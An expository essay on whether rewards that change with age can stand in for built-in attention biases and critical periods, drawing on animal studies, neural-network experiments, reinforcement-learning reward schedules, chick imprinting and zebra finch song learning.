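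There is good evidence for the attention bias. In *Spider vs. guns*, people found pictures of spiders faster than pictures of birds whether or not they were afraid of spiders, but showed no such bias for guns. *Preferential attentional engagement drives attentional bias to snakes in Japanese macaques* reports that pictures of snakes capture the attention of monkeys and people, but that neither species is slower to look away from them. *Human Young Children as well as Adults Demonstrate 'Superior' Rapid Snake Detection* cites work in which infants aged 8 to 14 months found snakes faster than flowers.

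Attention alone may not explain how infants respond to spiders and snakes. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* found that infants' pupils widened more at these animals, which suggests arousal as well as attention. But pupils also widen with interest, so the arousal may not be fear. A better test would pair snakes with something pleasant. If snakes only attract attention, children should learn that association unusually fast too, whereas preparedness theory predicts fast learning only for fear.

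Snakes also show why a reward for looking can be a poor replacement for an attention bias. A child who found the sight of a snake rewarding would look at snakes, but would also search for them. A penalty for seeing them would teach the child to look away, which is dangerous when a snake is close. A penalty for not watching a nearby snake would avoid both problems, but the reward system would then have to detect snakes that the child wasn't looking at, and the child would still miss the first snake.

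### Reduced social looking in autism

Autistic toddlers turn less towards faces and people calling their name than toddlers with other developmental delays do. The difference is visible as early as 12 months, according to *Reward processing differences in autism*. Researchers disagree about whether it begins with reward or with orienting. In 2012 Chevallier and colleagues set out a social motivation theory, which *Autistic Traits and Psychosocial Predictors of Depressive Symptoms* divides into orienting to social things, seeking them out as rewards, and working to maintain relationships. An infant who finds social contact less rewarding seeks less of it and so has fewer chances to learn social skills.

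The same chain of events could start with a weaker orienting reflex. The infant would see fewer faces, learn less about them and have fewer chances to discover that company is pleasant. By school age, both routes could lead to little social looking and a weak response to social reward. A brain scan of an older child or an adult therefore can't easily show which came first.

The evidence on reward is mixed. *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* found a difficulty specific to social rewards, as the theory first predicted. But *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of brain scans that found differences for both social and nonsocial rewards. *Autistic Traits Affect Reward Anticipation but not Reception* cites other studies that found no difference, or even stronger responses to reward in autistic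 people. Part of the problem is that many questionnaires combine orienting, seeking and maintaining in one score.

Measuring effort distinguishes the explanations better than measuring looking does. *From early markers to neuro-developmental mechanisms of autism* cites a computer task in which autistic children worked as hard to see faces as other children did. This is hard to explain by a general lack of reward from faces, and easier to explain by weaker orienting. But it is a single result, and children old enough for the task have had years to learn how rewarding faces are.

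Kim and colleagues also suggest that autistic children may differ in the kind of curiosity that drives their learning. In their simulations, for most of training, a learner's early attention to animate spheres predicted its final skill better than its early skill did. They have not tested the idea in children.

### Telling the accounts apart

Three observations distinguish the explanations: what an animal does when it first sees something, whether it will work to see it, and whether it will still work to see it after *devaluation*, when the experimenter makes an outcome less attractive. For example, an infant might look at faces because faces usually come before milk. An experimenter could feed the infant until it no longer wanted milk, then see whether it would still pull a cord that made a face appear.

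| Why the infant looks at faces | First sight of a face | Pulls a cord to see a face | After a full feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a face is rewarding, and it learns by trial and error | No preference | Yes, once it has learned | Keeps pulling |
| Faces predict milk, and it learns by trial and error | No preference | Yes, once it has learned | Keeps pulling at first |
| Faces predict milk, and it plans ahead | No preference | Yes, once it has learned | Stops at once |
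| It plans ahead and has built-in knowledge that faces are rewarding | Turns to it, if it can detect it and knows how to turn | Yes, once it knows what the cord does | Keeps pulling |
| A reflex turns its eyes | Turns to it | No, unless faces predict some other reward | Keeps looking |

No single column is enough to tell the infants apart. An infant with a reflex may learn that faces bring milk, and will then pull the cord as readily as the others. If it plans ahead, it would stop pulling after a full feed but still turn its eyes to any face that appeared, which would show that it had been pulling for milk. If it learns by trial and error, its stored value for the cord would stay high until it had pulled several times and got milk it didn't want. The experimenter would have to allow those pulls before concluding that it valued the face for its own sake.

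## Can a reward that changes with age replace a critical period?

Looking at something teaches an animal only if its brain can still learn from what it sees. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) describes an experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of young kittens. The kittens permanently lost vision in that eye.

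*A Critical Look at Critical Periods* uses *critical period* only for windows in which experience changes the brain permanently. A *sensitive period* lasts longer, and experience also has strong effects during it, but later experience can still alter them. Adults can learn a new language, for example, but someone who never heard certain speech sounds early in life permanently loses the ability to tell them apart.

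### Four kinds of timing

The simplest way for a critical period to end is for the learning rate to fall with age. *Childhood Trauma, the HPA Axis and Psychiatric Illnesses* reports that experience readily changes the pathway that locates sounds in young barn owls, but does so less readily as they approach adulthood.

The senses also mature. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* that newborns' vision is blurred, with poor colour, and sharpens as they develop. An older infant can therefore learn things from a scene that a newborn could not, even if both learn equally fast.

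Some rewards switch on late in development, as sexual rewards do at puberty. These rewards are already history-dependent, so this kind of timing doesn't need to be reduced to reward.

Finally, a critical period can end without an innate timetable, simply because of what the animal has already learned. Its learning rate, senses and rewards may all stay the same, but early learning leaves it in a state that later experience can hardly change.

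It is often unclear which of these ends a sensitive period in a real brain. *Childhood Trauma, the HPA Axis and Psychiatric Illnesses* lists three explanations from a review by Johnson: maturation or an outside trigger ends the period, learning ends itself, or the brain stays changeable while the constraints on it become stable. Self-ending learning can't be the full explanation, because specific molecular and cellular mechanisms control when sensitive periods start and stop, as *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* notes. Researchers can also reopen some sensitive periods by physiological means, according to *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*.

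### When reward can act as a learning rate

Whether a reward can imitate a falling learning rate depends on the learning rule. After each run of a task, the simplest policy-gradient learner changes the parameters θ of its policy by

Δθ = αRd

where R is the total reward for the run and d is the direction that makes the actions it just took more likely. Since α and R multiply each other, halving every reward has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the reward for a successful run drops from 1 to 0.2 at six months. Each success then changes the policy by 0.02d, just as it would with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.02. If the reward drops to zero, learning stops and the learner keeps its habits.

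This reward depends only on age and on what happens in the run. If the experimenter changes it only between runs, the two learners have identical parameters after every run, so they behave identically in new situations. They differ only in which policies are optimal. Under a reward of zero, every policy is equally good, and the learner keeps its old one only because nothing changes its parameters.

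Common refinements break this equivalence. Many policy-gradient learners subtract their average past reward from R. If that average is 0.8 and the reward drops to zero, each run counts as −0.8 at first, which makes whatever the learner just did less likely. These changes cancel out on average, but the policy keeps shifting at random until the running average also reaches zero. Other learners use Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent steps. Halving every reward then has almost no lasting effect, because the typical step halves too.

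Animals, too, can learn without reward. *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which the psychologist Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze without food. Once he introduced food, these rats did better than rats that had received it from the start. They had evidently learned about the maze without any food, though exploring may itself have been rewarding, as opening boxes was for the simulated learner whose food came late.

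### Freezing a learner that predicts rewards

A learner with value estimates unlearns what it has learned if the reward drops to zero. Suppose an infant has learned that a glance brings a reward of 1 and no later reward, so its value estimate is 1. If the reward drops to zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.9, then to 0.81, and after 22 glances it is below 0.1. Setting the learning rate to zero instead would have kept the estimate at 1.

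To freeze the estimate, the reward has to make the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s) equal to zero:

r = V(s) − γV(s′)

For the infant that turned from a wall worth 0.23 to a face worth 0.5, with γ = 0.8, the freezing reward is 0.23 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.17. Keeping the infant's expectations unchanged therefore requires a small penalty for finding a face. If the infant turns to something worth 0 instead, it requires a reward of 0.23.

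A similar formula slows learning without stopping it. To multiply the learning rate by c, the reward has to be

r′ = V(s) − γV(s′) + c[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If the ordinary reward for the face is 1 and c = 0.5, then r′ = −0.17 + 0.5 × 1.17 = 0.415. The formula for r′ extends the earlier formula for the associability of a single cue to include later rewards.

Like that formula, these rewards depend on the learner. Once the estimates stop changing, so does the freezing reward, and one could then write it as a fixed table for that individual. But two infants with different upbringings would need different tables. A genome can't contain either table in advance, although it could contain the rule for computing them.

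The freezing reward also makes the learner's current estimates correct by definition, whatever they are. For Q-learning, this reward is Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′). If an infant has come to expect milk from strangers, its reward system must respond as if strangers brought milk, even when they don't. An infant with a learning rate of zero would make the same choices, but its reward system could still register that no milk came.

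### Locking one skill while others develop

Even this reward can't end one critical period and leave another open if both skills use the same experience, because a reward changes only the size of a learning step, as with the light and the tone. Suppose one connection in an adult owl's brain helps it locate a rustle, and another helps it predict whether the rustle means food. A built-in timetable can stop the first connection from changing while the second can still change. A reward that stops the first from changing also stops the owl from learning which sounds mean food.

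Practising singing and foraging at different times helps only if the two skills are stored separately. If the bird's values are stored in a table, the reward could freeze the entries for singing whenever the bird sings and let it learn normally while it forages. In a network, learning to forage may change connections that singing also uses, so a bird that forages badly and has to learn can damage its song even though nothing is wrong with the reward.

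Real animals seem to have separate timetables for different traits. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* notes that sensitive periods can differ in timing within the same individual. For example, when children move from harsh conditions into supportive adoptive homes, their cognitive and emotional systems adjust at different rates.

### Networks that lose something for good

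Artificial networks can develop critical periods without a built-in timetable. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to sort photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into categories. To imitate a cataract, they began with blurred images, made by shrinking each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. After a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training images, they switched to clear images and trained the network for another 160 epochs.

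If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen clear images throughout. At worst, it made about three times as many errors. A separate test blurred the images for 40 epochs starting at different points in training. Blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, during rapid early learning, and later blur did little or no harm.

| Temporary change early in training | Lasting effect |
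|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe loss of accuracy |
| Random noise instead of images | Milder loss |
| Images upside down | Almost none |
| Category labels swapped around | Almost none |

Swapping the labels changes which answers are correct, so it is the closest of these to a temporary change in reward. The network recovered from it quickly, but not from blur, which left the correct answers unchanged. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail doesn't exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about real images. They point to a parallel in animals, in which early darkness can lengthen the critical period.

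This suggests that reward could keep a self-closing window open. In the simplest policy-gradient learner, a reward of zero while the images were blurred would prevent the network from learning the wrong thing, and the window would stay open until the images cleared. But the network would learn nothing else in the meantime.

Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on each layer's connections. A network trained on clear images relied mostly on its middle layers. One trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied more on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after training switched to clear images. If the blur ended earlier, the network could partly reorganise. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) looks for a systematic way to identify the epoch at which critical periods emerge, partly so that engineers can limit resource-intensive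 training measures to when they help.

### Two eyes in competition

Kleinman and colleagues tested whether critical periods depended on details of the networks or the training method. They used *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add, and kept the learning rate constant. The network had two pathways, like two eyes, with four layers each, and it summed their outputs.

When one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned everything, and the blocked pathway did not catch up. A pathway blocked in the middle of training missed only the features that the network had not yet learned. Blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had a negligible effect.

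A smaller example shows why. Suppose each eye has two connections in a row, both of strength a for the left eye and both of strength b for the right. The left eye then contributes a² to the output and the right eye b², and the target is 1. Each connection changes in proportion to the error times the strength of the other connection in its pathway, so every lesson with both eyes open multiplies a and b by the same factor.

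Both strengths start at 0.1. If we cover the right eye until a reaches 0.9, the left connections become nine times as strong as the right ones. That ratio holds once both eyes are open, so the left eye contributes 0.988 and the right eye 0.012. With both eyes open from the start, each would contribute 0.5. Covering the right eye after that would change nothing, as long as the left eye's connections did not change in the meantime.

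Depth makes the imbalance worse. If each eye had only one connection, starting at 0.01, the left eye's connection might reach 0.81 while the right eye is covered. Once the right eye is uncovered, each connection would grow by 0.09, half the remaining error of 0.18. The right eye would then contribute 0.10, about eight times as much as in the deeper network. Kleinman and colleagues likewise found that the same early deficit had a larger effect in deeper networks.

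No change in the target, at any age, can restore the balance in the two-connection example. A different target changes only the error, which multiplies both strengths by the same factor, so their ratio remains nine to one. Increasing the learning rate doesn't help either. As with the light and the tone, the remedy is a change in experience. Covering the left eye for a while helps because the error then reaches only the right eye's connection.

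The stronger eye blocks the weaker one, much as a light that already predicts food blocks learning about a tone. Kleinman and colleagues tested this by blocking one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently removing a single feature from the other. Once unblocked, the first pathway learned only that feature. They modelled the test on an experiment by Guillery, who covered one of an animal's eyes and damaged part of the retina in the other.

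### Reopening the window with a higher learning rate

A newer experiment complicates the idea that networks permanently lose their flexibility. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main blur experiment with a ResNet-18 network and found the same lasting loss. But the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent every epoch. After 100 epochs of blur it was about 0.005, so the network began training on clear images with about a twentieth of the learning rate that an undamaged network started with.

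Pawlak then reset the learning rate to 0.1 when the blur ended, which nearly closed the gap. In a related experiment, the network trained on only 1,000 clear images in its early epochs, then on the full set. This caused an even larger gap, which the reset closed completely. Higher restart values led to better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs worsened performance, because the learning rate was still above 0.001 at that point.

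Much of the loss in this set-up therefore came from training on clear images at too low a learning rate. But a falling learning rate can't be the only cause, because Achille and colleagues and Kleinman and colleagues also found critical periods with a fixed rate. Pawlak suggests that a low or fixed rate can trap a network in a narrow region of possible solutions, and that larger steps let it escape. If so, early training puts the network in that region, and the learning rate determines whether it can leave. In their fixed-rate version of the main experiment, Achille and colleagues used a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the rate at which Pawlak's network recovered.

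Resetting the learning rate after 100 epochs multiplies it by about 21 for the rest of training. Multiplying the training objective by 21 would produce the same steps, apart from the small pull towards zero that many networks apply to their connections. In the simplest policy-gradient learner, making the reward 21 times as large would have the same effect. A larger reward could therefore reopen this kind of window without changing what the reward teaches.

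A reset works less well when the early damage is selective. Pawlak corrupted the images of only some categories, and the network later confused those categories with others even when its overall accuracy was high. Raising the learning rate changes every connection, including those that were already right. This is the practical version of the owl's problem, in which one number could not protect one skill while changing another.

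### What reward schedules can achieve

Park and colleagues used a reward schedule inspired by toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue specific goals. At first, their simulated agents received a reward only for reaching a goal. Later they also received a potential-based reward for getting closer to it. As with other potentials that change over time, adding this reward doesn't change the best policies.

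The switch came after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. Park and colleagues compared these schedules with the goal reward alone, with both rewards throughout, and with the reverse order.

| Task | Goal reward only | Both throughout | Added after 1/12, 1/6, 1/4 of training | Reverse order, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 142.4 |
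| Balancing a pole and reaching a goal | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5, 65.7, 94.2 | 0 |
| Finding a goal in a playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 | 17.6 |

The same schedule performed best on every task, but the best time to switch varied. In the landing task, switching after a sixth of training gave by far the worst result, with large differences between runs. Park and colleagues say that the best switch falls in the first third of training, like an early critical period in toddlers. However, all three switch times they tested were in the first quarter, so the experiment could not have found a later optimum.

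The schedule also leaves the agent able to learn throughout, though it changes how the agent explores and how fast it learns. With the reverse order, the robot arm scored zero, the same as an arm that never received the extra reward. The early reward left no lasting ability, either because the arm had not learned to reach by the time the extra reward stopped or because it lost the skill afterwards.

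Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an evolutionary search choose the schedule. The reward at time t was

r(t) = task reward + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × reactivity]

Here α, β and γ are weights that vary during training. The agency reward is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it carries. The novelty reward is larger for states the agent has rarely visited, and the reactivity reward is larger the closer the agent is to the goal. The three rewards imitate motives that become prominent in early infancy, later infancy and adolescence respectively.

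Fifteen numbers describe each schedule. Four search methods each tested schedules by training a new agent with every one, and kept the schedule whose agent scored best on the task itself. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents with each winning schedule on two grid puzzles that involve finding a key and unlocking a door.

| Reward schedule | DoorKey score | KeyCorridor score |
|---|---|---|
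| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The same in reverse | 0 | 0.628 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

The gains are small. On DoorKey, the best schedule from four attempts beat the task reward by 0.076, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference. On KeyCorridor, the advantage of 0.031 is well within chance variation, and three of the four search methods found schedules that did worse there than no schedule.

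All the evolved schedules began with novelty. The schedule in biological order scored zero on both puzzles, but that isn't much evidence against the order, because equal weights without any order also scored zero. The three extra rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. For instance, reactivity rewards the agent at every step for staying near the goal, and finishing the puzzle ends those rewards.

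### Changing what the learner can see

The same paper cites Arditi and colleagues (2025), who gradually widened what an agent could observe instead of changing its rewards over time. This sped up learning and improved the final policy. Neither study compared both kinds of schedule on the same learner and task, so the two studies don't show which works better.

Nagai, Asada and Hosoda (2002), in *Developmental Learning Model for Joint Attention*, taught a robot to look at a caregiver's face and turn its cameras to the object she was looking at. The robot received a reward of 1 if its gaze landed close enough to the object and 0 otherwise. In one version, the caregiver accepted large errors at first and became stricter as the robot improved. In another, the robot's vision was blurred at first and became sharper as the robot improved. A third version combined the two changes, and a fourth had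 sharp vision and a strict caregiver from the start.

The changing reward sped up learning, while the changing vision slowed it down. Both improved the robot's final accuracy on new inputs, but the changing vision helped more, and combining the two helped most. Nagai and colleagues suggest that blur made the robot learn the general relation between a face and a direction before it could see the details. A lenient reward doesn't require the robot to use details, but it doesn't stop a robot with sharp vision from relying on them.

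The robot also shows how much the effect of a reward depends on the learning rule. It kept its connections unchanged after a reward of 1 and altered them at random after a reward of 0. A constant reward of 1 would therefore leave its connections as they were, while a constant reward of 0 would keep them changing at random.

Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, compared the effects of maturing senses and falling learning rates. They trained networks for 100 epochs to recognise objects from 1,000 categories, always with the same objective. Networks that saw blurred images for the first 50 epochs and clear images for the last 50 did best overall on a mix of clear and blurred test images. The reverse order gave no such advantage.

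Lowering the learning rate halfway through added at most 6 percentage points, mainly on blurred images. Some of this gain probably didn't come from protecting what the networks learned early, because networks that saw the blurred images last also improved slightly on them. The order of the images mattered more than lowering the learning rate. Achille and colleagues found that early blur harmed their networks, but they were interested in how well a network recovers on clear images, while Vogelsang and colleagues also counted performance on blurred ones.

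Abilities other than vision mature too. In *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025) asked why two-month-olds, unlike newborns, behave differently when sounds depend on what they do with their mouths. They compared seven possible causes, including a preference for novelty, greater strength and better memory. Growing memory was a key factor both in a model that learned from rewards and in one that did not.

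Widening a learner's senses can also leave it with habits that no longer suit it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes robot agents that first learned with exact information about their surroundings and then had to rely on perception. They tended to patch their early strategy instead of reorganising it. Patching helped when the strategy still worked with perception, but hurt when the strategy needed more precision than perception could provide.

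## Are imprinting and song learning matters of reward or of timing?

A newly hatched chick or duckling will approach almost any conspicuous object. After an hour or two with one object, it stays close to that object and avoids others. This narrowing of a young bird's social behaviour is called *filial imprinting*. The object is normally the mother, but *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes chicks that became attached to coloured balls, cylinders and a rotating red box. A chick twitters softly near its object and gives shrill distress calls if someone takes the object away.

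Konrad Lorenz argued in the 1930s that imprinting differed from other learning because it needed no reward such as food or warmth, happened only in a critical period and could not be reversed. Experimenters have since varied what young birds see, when they see it and what rewards come with it, which makes imprinting a good case for separating the effects of attention, timing and reward.

### What chicks prefer before they have seen anything

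Untrained chicks slightly prefer red lights to yellow ones. They also develop a more specific preference, which Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn discovered by hatching chicks in darkness. When the chicks were about 24 hours old, the researchers put them in running wheels for two hours, still in the dark, and later let them choose between a stuffed jungle fowl and a rotating red box. The chicks had no preference two hours after running, but they preferred the fowl a day after. Chicks that had not run never developed the preference, and running helped only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching. The chicks seem to be attracted to a head and neck, and they preferred a stuffed duck or polecat as strongly as a fowl.

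Reward can't have taught the chicks this preference, because they had never seen a head or a neck. Running in the dark also gave them no information about what a hen looks like, so it must have triggered a bias whose content was already there. *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference* (Miura, Aoki and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. Chicks that imprint on a rotating toy in their first few days also come to prefer animations of a walking chick, although the toy doesn't walk.

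This built-in preference adds to what the chick learns. Between the first and second tests, attraction to the fowl grew whether chicks had been trained on the fowl, trained on the box or shown only a white light, but the effect of training stayed the same. Chicks that had already developed the preference could still become attached to the box.

### An attempt to reduce imprinting to reward

Hoffman and Ratner proposed a reduction of imprinting to reward in *A reinforcement model of imprinting* (1973). It has three parts:

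1. Some kinds of stimulation, above all visual motion, comfort a newly hatched bird from the start.
2. The colour, size and shape of a moving object accompany its motion, so they come to comfort the bird too, much as a light that precedes food comes to predict food.
3. A fear of unfamiliar things develops as the bird matures, which makes later attachments difficult. Hoffman, in *Imprinting*, a later summary, puts its onset at about the third day.

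In reinforcement-learning terms, motion is rewarding, the moving object's other features acquire value, and unfamiliar objects bring a penalty that grows with age. The reward depends on history and the learning rate never changes, so the model explains a critical period by a change in reward alone.

For example, suppose a moving object gives a reward of 1. The penalty for an unfamiliar object is 0 on the first day and 2 on the fifth, and it halves with each session the bird spends near the object. A one-day-old duckling gets 1 from the start. A five-day-old gets −1 in its first session, then 0, 0.5 and 0.75. If it is free to leave, it will leave after the first session and never discover that the object becomes pleasant. The window is then closed by avoidance, just as a low starting value keeps a young monkey away from harmless snakes, and an experimenter can open it by keeping the bird near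 the object.

Eiserer (1980), in *Development of filial attachment to static visual features of an imprinting object*, showed moving lights to four five-day-old ducklings in seven 15-minute sessions. The ducklings called in distress and kept away during the first one or two sessions, but then stayed close to the lights and often followed them.

There is also direct evidence that the sight of the object is rewarding. In *Imprinting and Attachment*, Bateson (2017) describes an experiment he and Reese published in 1969, in which chicks and wild mallard ducklings taken straight from a dark incubator quickly learned to press a pedal that turned on a flashing, rotating light. *Modification of ducklings' filial behavior by aversive stimulation* reports that punishment with electric shocks in the presence of the imprinting object made ducklings prefer unfamiliar objects to it.

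### Does the attachment behave like a learned value?

If an object's colour and shape have value only because they predict motion, that value should fade once the motion stops. Eiserer tested this with six ducklings that had learned to approach a row of coloured lights during an hour of exposure. Over the following days, he showed them the same lights, motionless and in a bright room, for 40 sessions of 15 minutes, and their approach did not weaken.

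The learning rule from the first section predicts a different result. Suppose the first hour brought the value of the lights to 90 per cent of its final level. At the same learning rate, each hour without reward should remove 90 per cent of what is left. After ten such hours, a ten-billionth of the value would remain.

Eiserer points out that defenders of the model can reply that some learned responses, such as rats' avoidance of a taste that once preceded illness, are also very slow to fade. They can also reply that the colour and motion belong to the same object and appear together, unlike the bell and food in a standard conditioning experiment, and that this might make the learning more durable.

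Hoffman's later summary contains a different reply, though he doesn't present it as one. He proposes that comforting objects make the brain release endorphins, its own opiates, and that after enough exposure the object's neutral features also trigger this release. If so, the lights themselves have become rewarding. Each motionless session then brings more reward, so there is no reason for the attachment to fade. The reduction still holds, but it now requires learning to change the reward function as well as the value estimates, and the rule for updating values doesn't explain how the reward function changes.

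Another difficulty is that ducklings can become attached to objects that don't move. Eiserer exposed newly hatched ducklings to lights for an hour. Four of the five that saw moving lights in a bright room became attached to them, as did three of the four that saw still lights in a dim room, where the lights stood out. None of the four that saw still lights in a bright room did. Motion may therefore matter only because it attracts attention, and ducklings may become attached to whatever they have looked at enough to find familiar. Eiserer objects to treating conspicuousness as itself rewarding because the list of innate rewards would then keep growing. The groups were very small, but five-day-old ducklings showed the same pattern.

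Bolhuis reviews tests of two further predictions that follow from the shared prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The first is blocking, which De Vos and Bolhuis tested by keeping chicks with two yellow cylinders or two red ones for six days, then with one yellow and one blue cylinder for a week. The chicks that already knew yellow became less attached to the blue cylinder than the others did, as the rule predicts. But they may just have stayed beside the yellow cylinder and seen less of the blue one, and Bolhuis says that other explanations still need testing.

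The second prediction is *overshadowing*, in which a striking cue takes up most of the learning and leaves little for a weaker one. Chicks find red objects more attractive than yellow ones, so they should learn less about the shape of a red object than about the shape of a yellow one. Van Kampen and De Vos found that they learned more. In another experiment, chicks saw two different objects together, and about half became strongly attached to each. Van Kampen and De Vos suggest that chicks attach themselves to whichever object first catches their attention, and study an attractive object more closely, so they learn more about all its features.

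A bias of attention would explain both results, but a reward for looking at red could have the same effect on shape learning, because a chick that looks longer at a red object also sees more of its shape. The results count against a shared prediction error more than against reward in general. (In *A framework for the study of filial imprinting*, van Kampen himself argues that the ordinary mechanisms of perceptual and associative learning can explain imprinting.)

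### A hormone that reopens the window

The reinforcement model attributes the end of the window to fear. In *Thyroid hormone determines the start of the sensitive period of imprinting*, Yamaguchi, Aoki and colleagues (2012) looked for a chemical cause by studying T3, the active form of thyroid hormone. T3 in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and falls to a low baseline by day five.

The chicks stayed in darkness until training, when they had two one-hour sessions with a rotating yellow LEGO block. In the test, each chick had 120 seconds to approach the yellow block or a red one, and its score was the time it spent near yellow minus the time it spent near red. Some chicks received a T3 injection half an hour before training. In one-day-old chicks, the injection produced a T3 concentration of about 20 nanograms per millilitre of blood serum. In four-day-olds, the effect depended on the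 dose, and the doses that worked produced concentrations similar to the natural levels in one-day-olds.

| Age at training | No injection | T3 half an hour before training | T3 several days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Attachment | Stronger attachment | – |
| 4 days | None | Strong attachment | Attachment, after T3 on day 1 |
| 6 days | None | Strong attachment | – |
| 8 days | None | No clear effect | Attachment, after T3 on day 1 or day 4 |
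| 10 days | None | No clear effect | – |

Blocking the enzyme that produces T3 prevented one-day-old chicks from imprinting normally. Training raised the level of T3 in the brain to 1.7 times that of untrained chicks, and chicks that had imprinted on one object on day one could imprint on another on day four. Early learning thus keeps the window open for later learning, whereas in artificial networks it closes the window.

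The hormone changes the bird and leaves the yellow block as it was. It could make the sight of the block more rewarding, reduce the chick's fear or raise its learning rate, and only the last would be a matter of timing rather than reward. Three of the findings help to separate these possibilities:

- T3 had no effect when chicks received it after training, so it doesn't simply make them bolder or more active during the test.
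- An injection on day one still helped on day eight, although half of the hormone disappears from a chick's blood in about an hour and a half. The hormone must have changed something lasting in the brain.
- Chicks that received T3 on day one were better on day four at learning to peck a blue bead for water and ignore a green one. A greater liking for moving objects would not help with this task, but a greater ability to learn would.

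Injecting caffeine, dopamine and three other substances into the brain region that stores the memory of the object did not reopen the window for imprinting. This is evidence against general arousal as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against reward, because dopamine may not act as a reward signal in this region.

A defender of the reinforcement model could still argue that T3 permanently reduces fear of novelty, since a less fearful chick would stay near a strange block and might also peck more readily at strange beads. The defender could add that the window does not close to everything, because Bolhuis cites work by Smith and Nott in which an object that also made sounds could induce chicks to follow it up to ten days after hatching. If learning has slowed but not stopped, a larger reward could compensate for the slowdown, as it can in the simplest policy-gradient learner. Bateson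 also notes that age affects imprinting and learning to press the pedal for a light in the same way. The light may become less rewarding with age, although slower learning would have the same effect.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by teaching four-day-old chicks to press a pedal for water, then having the pedal turn on the flashing light instead. If untreated chicks worked as hard for the light as chicks given T3 but formed no attachment to it, the hormone would change how much they learn, not how rewarding the light is. Until someone does this, the pecking task is the best evidence that the hormone acts on learning.

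A larger reward and the hormone could produce matching preferences and still differ in their effects. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes chicks trained for either 15 or 60 minutes. The next day both groups preferred the training object about equally, but the preference was more resistant to time spent with a new object in the chicks trained for longer. McCabe also notes that T3 cannot keep the window open beyond about ten days, so something else must help to close it.

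### A song that becomes the standard for reward

Young male zebra finches learn to sing in two stages. They first listen to an adult male, the tutor, and memorise his song. Later they practise, comparing what they hear themselves sing with what they remember. Nobody rewards them for a good copy. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, point out that reinforcement learning therefore needs a reward function that the bird constructs itself, using a standard it has learned.

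Dopamine seems to carry the result of the comparison. *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* reports that neurons in the finch's ventral tegmental area, a dopamine-producing part of the midbrain, fire differently when the bird hears errors in its own song. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment that used light to activate a pathway into this area whenever an adult bird sang a syllable at certain pitches. The bird learned to avoid those pitches, so the activation acted as a punishment. In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, Bengalese finches with less dopamine were worse at correcting errors that experimenters had introduced into what the birds heard, although no outside reward was involved.

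A simplified model of a single note shows the part that timing plays. Let x be the pitch of the tutor's note, m the pitch the young bird remembers and y the pitch it later sings. While the bird listens, its memory changes by

m ← m + η(x − m)

where η is a learning rate that falls to zero when the listening period ends. During practice, the reward is

r = −(y − m)²

which is highest when the bird sings exactly what it remembers. Suppose the tutor sings at 3.0 kilohertz, and after the listening period a neighbour sings at 3.5. Since η is now zero, m stays at 3.0 and practice brings the bird's own note to 3.0. If η had stayed at 0.1, hearing the neighbour 30 times would have moved m to 3.48, and the same practice would have produced the neighbour's note. The timetable for listening determines what the later reward is for.

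Gong and colleagues show how a brain might build such a standard. They simulated a network of auditory neurons that learns to cancel the tutor's song, so that it stays almost silent when the expected sounds arrive and responds when they don't. Each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins, without any reward. After training, the network responded strongly to a song with added noise, and its responses could teach a simple reinforcement learner to copy a real finch's song. When the researchers removed the traces of the tutor's song from the trained network, its error signal was smallest for sounds closer to silence. A bird with that standard could practise just as much without learning the tutor's song.

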